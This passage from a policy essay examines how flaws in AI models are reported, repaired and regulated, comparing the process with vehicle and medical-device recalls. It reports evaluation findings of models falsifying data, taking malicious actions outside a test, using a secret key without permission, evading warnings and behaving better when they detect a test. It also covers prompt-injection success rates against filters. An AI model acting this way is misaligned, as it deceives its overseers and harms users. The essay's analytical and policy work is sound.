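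These reasons are sound, but the condition that a fix be feasible is awkward. Nobody could update Medtronic's old insulin pumps, so an equivalent flaw in an AI system would fall outside Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, however dangerous it was. The developer also knows most about what is feasible, and it may prefer to call a difficult repair an unsolved scientific problem.

### Four ways to repair a model

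| Repair | How it works | What it leaves in place | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Separate software blocks or reroutes suspicious requests and answers | The model's ability to do harm | Harmless requests that look suspicious |
| Changed instructions | The model reads extra text before each conversation | The behaviour, wherever the text is missing or fails | Other tasks, if the model applies the text too broadly |
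| Further training | New examples adjust the weights | Failures that the examples did not cover | Behaviour that used to be good |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Copies that other people hold | Every product that relies on the model |

Filters are the closest equivalent to the block that Sprint placed on the Jeep's open port. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters to send queries on some risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The filters did not change the underlying model, which a small group of approved users got as Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. The November versions use the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos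 5.2* (2026).

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it did not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. One group of outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to write working attacks on known software flaws. They never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but they did in four sessions with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's automated audit also found that overall behaviour became slightly worse when a conversation was rerouted to a less well-behaved model.

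Changing a model's instructions can have a large effect on its behaviour. Without any instructions, Fable 5.1 failed to respond harmlessly to 5.33% of harmful requests. With the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website, that fell to 0.47%. But companies that build their own products on the model do not automatically get those instructions, and other instructions can make a model behave worse. When instructed to, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims that its own reasoning had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked.

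The UK's AISI saw a similar improvement when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly.

Further training changes the model itself, but all of a model's skills share the same weights, so improving one can damage another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on those about surveillance and influence operations. In one test, OpenAI's Astra tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol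 for searching for credentials in simulated coding work, and Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour.

These comparisons show why a developer has to repeat its other tests after retraining. The versions compared differ in many ways, so the comparisons do not show that a particular correction caused a particular regression. Medical device makers also retest after an update, but they can often trace which functions depend on the code they changed.

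A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after their release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Although no outside finding prompted this suspension, the same step would stop a dangerous model faster than any car recall, but it would also cut off every customer using the model safely.

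### How many clean tests are enough?

Engineers could explain why the Therac-25's added safety circuit would work whatever the software did, so the FDA could be confident without finding every bug. Developers can't make a comparable argument about a model's learned behaviour, so they mostly have to run the model many times and count the failures.

Suppose a tester runs a repaired model n times and sees no failure. The highest failure rate that is still plausible follows from a short calculation:

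1. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
4. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure.

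Short tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A tester who ran the task 500 times would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsified data (0.9983⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43). When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the falsification rate for that version of the task at 0.015%.

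Even such low rates matter when many people use a model. For a service that handles 10 million tasks a day, a number chosen only for illustration:

- A failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day.
- A rate of 0.015% means 1,500 failures a day.
- Showing that the service fails less than once a day would take 30 million clean trials.

How much this matters depends on the failure. People may tolerate ten thousand slightly flattering answers a day, but not ten thousand deleted databases. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and found 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a rate of 0.063%. In one, the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. At a million similar tasks a day, that rate would produce about 630 such actions daily, though OpenAI warned that its internal work does not directly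 measure what happens elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, and a determined attacker makes sure that it does not. Attackers search for the rare inputs that work, learn from each refusal and reuse whatever succeeds. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 known attacks that hide malicious instructions in text the model reads. OpenAI reported an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the numbers would work out as follows:

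- One attempt: 1 − 0.915^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%
- One hundred attempts: 1 − 0.915^(100/15) ≈ 45%

The second figure is only a rough guide, since some targets are much easier than others. But it shows how a system that resists more than 99% of single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. An attacker who finds a reliable prompt can also share it, and the average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk from that prompt.

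A developer might also train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a report while close variants still work. Transluce may therefore withhold some of its attack prompts and use them later to test the fix.

### The same flaw in several companies' models

When several carmakers used the same Harman radio or Megamos chip, they could trace a weakness to that part, but AI models can share a flaw without sharing a component. AISI designed its hacking exercise for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. In the simulated exercise, Astra also wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Similar training methods may explain the resemblance, but the exercise does not establish the cause.

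Each developer therefore has to check its own model for the flaw and develop its own fix. If Transluce believes a security vulnerability could transfer to other systems, it may share the details with other developers and with companies that host the affected models. This protects more users, but more people then know about the weakness before everyone has fixed it, and the slowest developer's users stay exposed the longest.

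### Open weights and hosted models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it privately. These developers can publish a corrected version, but they generally cannot find every copy of the old one or make anyone replace it. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, could mail USB drives to Jeep owners because it knew where to find them.

Users can also undo the repair. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of controlling AI models in use and concluded that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, can remove safeguards built into the model. Controls outside the model, such as a hosting company's filters, can survive fine-tuning, but they do not apply to a copy on somebody's own computer. A recall could remove a dangerous model from the main hosting platforms without affecting private copies.

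This also affects what a finder should publish. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when nobody could feasibly patch the affected systems. The car-key researchers faced a similar problem with millions of cars already on the road. But open weights help outside researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later.

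A developer can correct a hosted model for every user at once, whereas Tesla's remote updates could miss cars that were offline. But outsiders may not know which version of a hosted model they are testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records a change to some of the model's safeguards two days after launch. Anthropic announced that change in a changelog, but users cannot independently confirm that the changelog lists every change.

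The model that answers may not be the one the tester chose, even on a single day. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool and sometimes received answers from Opus 4.8 after a filter flagged their prompts. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. If a researcher's demonstration stops working, the developer may have retrained the model, added a filter or sent the request to another model, and each leaves a different weakness.

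### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's defeat device made its diesels run cleanly only when they detected an official test. AI models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell them apart. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models in the study.

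That experiment measured an ability the models showed when asked, and they might not use it otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied, but that difference might not change what the models do either.

The evidence on whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects" from test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

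A small experiment in November 2026 is closer to the Volkswagen case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice called the work very tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the graders wanted, which is slightly different from a model recognising a test unaided.

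In larger samples, Anthropic's auditors linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of their records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The most useful number would be how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, but Anthropic gave little indication of that or of the direction of the change.

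The main difference from Volkswagen is intent, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device to cheat. There is no evidence here that anyone at an AI lab designed a model to behave better in tests, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude say it should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model may also behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing there is real, whereas Volkswagen's cars were always cleaner in the laboratory. Astra often considered the possibility that nothing was real during AISI's exercise, and AISI could not yet say how much this had influenced the attacks.

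Labs and their testers have also been more open about the problem than Volkswagen was. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic saying it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the scenarios. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo gave test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way about the model.

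The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks is a rough equivalent, because the tasks came from real work. A model used to pick out the original record from Astra's simulated one was wrong 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model had shown such signs, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test awareness stated in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. Outsiders can use a hosted model as any customer would, much as the researchers rented their Volkswagen, but they don't have the company's records of real work to build a test like this one.

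## Which of the institutions behind genuine fixes exist for AI?

Some of the conditions behind earlier repairs need no institution, and AI already has them. Outsiders can demonstrate a flaw on a real model and publish it, naming the developer, and the developer can change a hosted model for every user at once. But in the best repairs to cars, aircraft and medical devices, someone outside the company also checked the fix, and usually a regulator could stop sales or use. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model. American states rely mainly on penalties, and outside checks of a repair are still mostly voluntary. Most AI laws require a report only after something has gone badly wrong.

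### What must developers report?

An American carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days, even if nobody has crashed. AI laws usually require a report only after an incident.

| Rule | Applies from | What the developer reports | To whom | How fast | Does an outside finding alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | August 2025 | Serious incidents and possible corrections | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No |
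| EU code of practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | The same, with an analysis of the cause | The same | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Rarely |
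| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | Probably rarely |

The EU's first duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Incidents that the model causes indirectly also count.

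The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period. The law firm BCLP also reports a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. But Latham & Watkins, another law firm, thinks the code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear, which gives developers some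 leeway.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main group of rules will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws will apply from August 2028. Systems already on sale by December 2027 will be mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made these changes, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

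One of the postponed duties would make some quiet patches unlawful. The amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), requires a company to investigate a serious incident and correct the system. While investigating, the company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This matters for AI because retraining a model may leave outsiders unable to repeat the original failure.

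California's SB 53 sets a much higher bar for what counts as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three types: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only type that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

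Mayer Brown (2025) gives the deadlines in the table and notes that the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced the 72-hour deadline and a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

A death after a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves could count as a serious incident in the EU, but would probably not meet the definition in California's SB 53. The break-ins during Irregular's faulty tests probably didn't meet it either, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. So SB 53 would probably have allowed Google's seven weeks of silence about Gemini.

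### Can an outsider start the process?

A carmaker's duty to report can start with the discovery of a hazard. An AI developer generally has no such duty when a researcher shows that its model could help someone cause a disaster. Signatories of the EU code must look for incidents in research papers, news reports and incident databases, and must let third parties report them. This makes it harder for a developer to say it had not heard of a harm, but a finding of danger without harm does not trigger the duty to report.

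The closest thing to a duty triggered by an outside finding is an EU ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that produce such material in a foreseeable and reproducible way because they lack adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council, a developer should take reasonable corrective measures when someone reports a way around those safeguards. A user who shows that an image generator's filter is easy to bypass therefore puts the company under legal pressure to fix it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

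This approach suits a narrow harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent. It would be harder to apply to flattery or deception, because regulators would first have to agree on how much of either to allow.

Outsiders also have some ways to reach the authorities directly:

- Anyone in the EU who believes that an AI system breaks the Act can complain to the national authority responsible for it. The AI Office can also act on such complaints when it supervises the system itself.
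- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.
- A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU.
- Members of the public in California can report a critical safety incident. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

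The scientists' alert is the most promising route for a serious finding, because it does not require an incident and can lead the Commission to test the model. An independent researcher would first have to persuade the panel to issue one. More people can file complaints, but the authorities only have to take them into account, and the Act sets no deadline for answering the person who complains. When a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request, the office must say within four months whether it will act. American car owners who petition NHTSA have a similar right to an answer, although the agency often responds late.

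### Who can order a developer to withdraw a model?

Volkswagen admitted its defeat device after regulators threatened not to approve its next cars. The EU has no comparable approval for general-purpose models. Developers who sign the code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, but they don't need its permission. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models on August 2, 2026, and its main options are:

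1. Demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or the model may pose a systemic risk.
3. Ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls the third step a request, but the fine makes it close to an order. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a €600 million fine. When NHTSA questioned Tesla in 2021, the largest penalty it could threaten for ignoring the questions was about $115 million. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know whether it will use them well, and NHTSA and the FDA often left their own strong powers unused.

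The AI Office also supervises most products that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot. For these products, it can inspect the company's premises, order it to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. An early order to preserve documents might have saved some of the files that Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted. National authorities supervise most other AI products. If one of these products breaks the rules and poses a risk, they can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.

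Once the rules for high-risk uses apply, a national authority will be able to demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. NHTSA did not order a recall of the Hyundais and Kias that lacked immobilisers, partly because no federal rule required the device. This power suits AI because nobody can write a rule in advance for every way a model might fail.

American law offers much less. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, according to Brookings, and gives no agency the power to recall models. The federal government can stop a model by other means. In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a researcher with evidence of a flaw has no obvious way to invoke export controls. Congress has not created a general recall power for AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard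 Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems.

### Are the finders protected?

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks in American copyright law. Researchers had asked for permission to bypass technical barriers when testing models for bias and other harmful output. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, accepted that the research mattered but concluded that companies' control over accounts and terms of service hindered it more than the ban did. A copyright exemption could not change that control. The existing exemption for good-faith security research remained, and the next regular review is due in 2027.

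The Register's diagnosis fits what researchers report. A person who tests a chatbot for flattery may breach a contract even if they bypass no security measures. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a company that interprets these terms strictly could apply them to almost any large test. They want developers to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's published rules for testing. About two-thirds of vendors' disclosure policies that mention AI already contain some kind of safe harbour. A promise not to sue is still incomplete if the company can close the researcher's account, because the researcher then cannot check whether a later fix works.

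disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven US states, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills neither impose duties on researchers nor give them a safe harbour.

The bills make large developers plan for the risk that someone will use their models in a catastrophic cyberattack. The group disclose.io worries that a cautious developer may respond by refusing more requests that merely look like hacking, including those from a researcher who has the owner's permission to test a system. It presents this as an inference, and labs already refused many such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests, but it does not require developers to allow those tests.

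Employees have more protection than outsiders. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the EU's general whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. Such protection could have helped the Boeing engineers who worried about the 737 MAX, but not Santamarta, who never worked there.

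Some evaluators now pressure developers to protect researchers. Transluce may publish findings without first notifying the developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A developer that wants time to prepare a fix therefore has a reason to offer a safe harbour. This works best for well-known evaluators, since a company may not care whether an unknown researcher gives it notice.

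### A form without a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three institutions modelled on those in software security. AI now has one of them, part of another, and little of the third.

| Proposal | What it would do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flaw report | Give every developer the same details, including how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears | The FLARE-AI form exists, but no law requires developers to accept it |
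| Flaw bounties | Pay for reports of harmful behaviour as well as security holes, with a safe harbour | Many labs pay for security flaws, but few pay for behavioural ones |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Send reports to every affected company and set publication dates | FLARE-AI can send copies, but no central body seems to set dates |

The failure rate in the standard report matters because a model may misbehave only once in a thousand attempts. If the researcher records the rate, a developer can't fairly dismiss the report after ten clean answers, and both sides can later measure whether a repair reduced the problem.

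Longpre and Appel want the missing centre to alert data suppliers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies as well as the model's developer. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret and consider requests for more time. In the Megamos case, the academics first told only the chip's maker about the weakness, and a coordinator could have told Volkswagen months earlier. An AI developer may have thousands of customers who build on its model, so a single researcher is unlikely to find them all.

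### Who checks the repair?

The EU has a legal basis for outside checks of a fix, since the Commission can appoint experts and fine a developer that denies them access. Under draft rules from April 2026, this access could include a model's weights, the computers that run it, and any access the developer gives its own staff (Future of Life Institute, 2026). An expert could then look for a hidden change in behaviour as well as run more prompts. But no rule requires the Commission to retest a model every time a developer announces a fix.

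Elsewhere, evaluators depend on access that developers choose to give. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote a standard, AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows AEF-1, does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance. It does withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether these redactions materially affect its conclusions.

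AEF-1 gives evaluators a common position when they negotiate with a lab, but it cannot make the lab give them access. Transluce admits that a confidentiality agreement may sometimes stop it from following its own disclosure policy. IOActive accepted similar terms from Boeing and then received no technical explanation.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding system, in which independent auditors would examine a company's safety claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to its models. They describe four levels of assurance:

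- AAL-1, the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

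Only a top-level audit would have caught Volkswagen. A lower-level audit can still reveal honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deception, but it does not prove that nobody hid anything.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This suits AI better than a certificate that lasts for years, because a developer may retrain a model or add a filter days after the audit. An auditor who approves a repair would also need to check it again after the next major update.

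### Confidential reporting

NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots works partly because NASA cannot punish them. AI has no close equivalent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and exempts some reports from the state's public records law, according to Sidley. But the state can also seek penalties, and the public sees little of what the reports contain.

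*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommends a system for collecting reports of harm after models are in use. It notes that regulators may already have the authority to act on many of these reports. For example, a hospital's report about a medical chatbot could go to the FDA without Congress creating a new AI agency.

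An AI version of NASA's system would need a limited promise of leniency and an independent organisation to receive reports, remove names and publish the lessons. An engineer might then report, before anyone outside noticed, that a model had escaped a test environment. Other labs could check their own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's public disclosure. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed account could easily identify the lab and perhaps the employee.

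### Four objections

More reporting could overwhelm the people who have to read the reports. AI tools can produce plausible reports faster than staff can check them, and a common form that sends one report to many companies multiplies the work. Longpre and Appel expect standard fields and priority tags to make sorting easier, but a tag helps only if someone checks it. NHTSA left many of its records of possible defects without a priority score even after it hired more staff. Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds for what people must report, which could limit the volume. But a high threshold, like the one in SB 53, excludes incidents that hurt nobody but give early warning.

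A coordination centre would also hold details of unrepaired flaws that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. A leak of instructions for making a model help with biological weapons could do far more harm than the delay the centre was meant to prevent. Evaluators already reduce this risk by withholding the most dangerous details. A centre could also store only a summary, while the finder sends the working attack straight to the developer. But if too few people can see the details, other companies can't tell whether their own models have the same flaw. The centre would have to decide case by case who needs the full report.

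Evaluators who depend on labs for money and access may become reluctant to criticise them. The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees shows how serious this problem can be even when a government agency is nominally in charge. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking jobs at the companies they audit. Their proposal also includes a non-profit body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones.

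How to pay evaluators is a harder problem. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that the leading labs pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, so that no evaluator depends on one company. Pooling would weaken any one lab's influence, but evaluators could still fear offending the whole industry unless someone outside it decides who gets the money. Access raises the same concern, and the EU's approach is stronger there because an expert appointed by the Commission does not need the lab's goodwill.

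Early rules may also lock in immature methods. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has stopped deceiving people, so a law that required a particular test could reward developers for passing it long after better tests existed. American emissions rules had this weakness, since Volkswagen could design its software around a published driving schedule. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape a technology for years, but they conclude that governments should make those choices carefully and keep them easy to revise. The EU's delay shows the opposite danger, since developers of high-risk systems gained at least a year partly because the technical standards were late.

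The objection is much stronger against rules that prescribe a test than against rules about reporting. A deadline for answering a researcher, or a duty to tell users what a patch changed, does not depend on which evaluation method turns out to be best.
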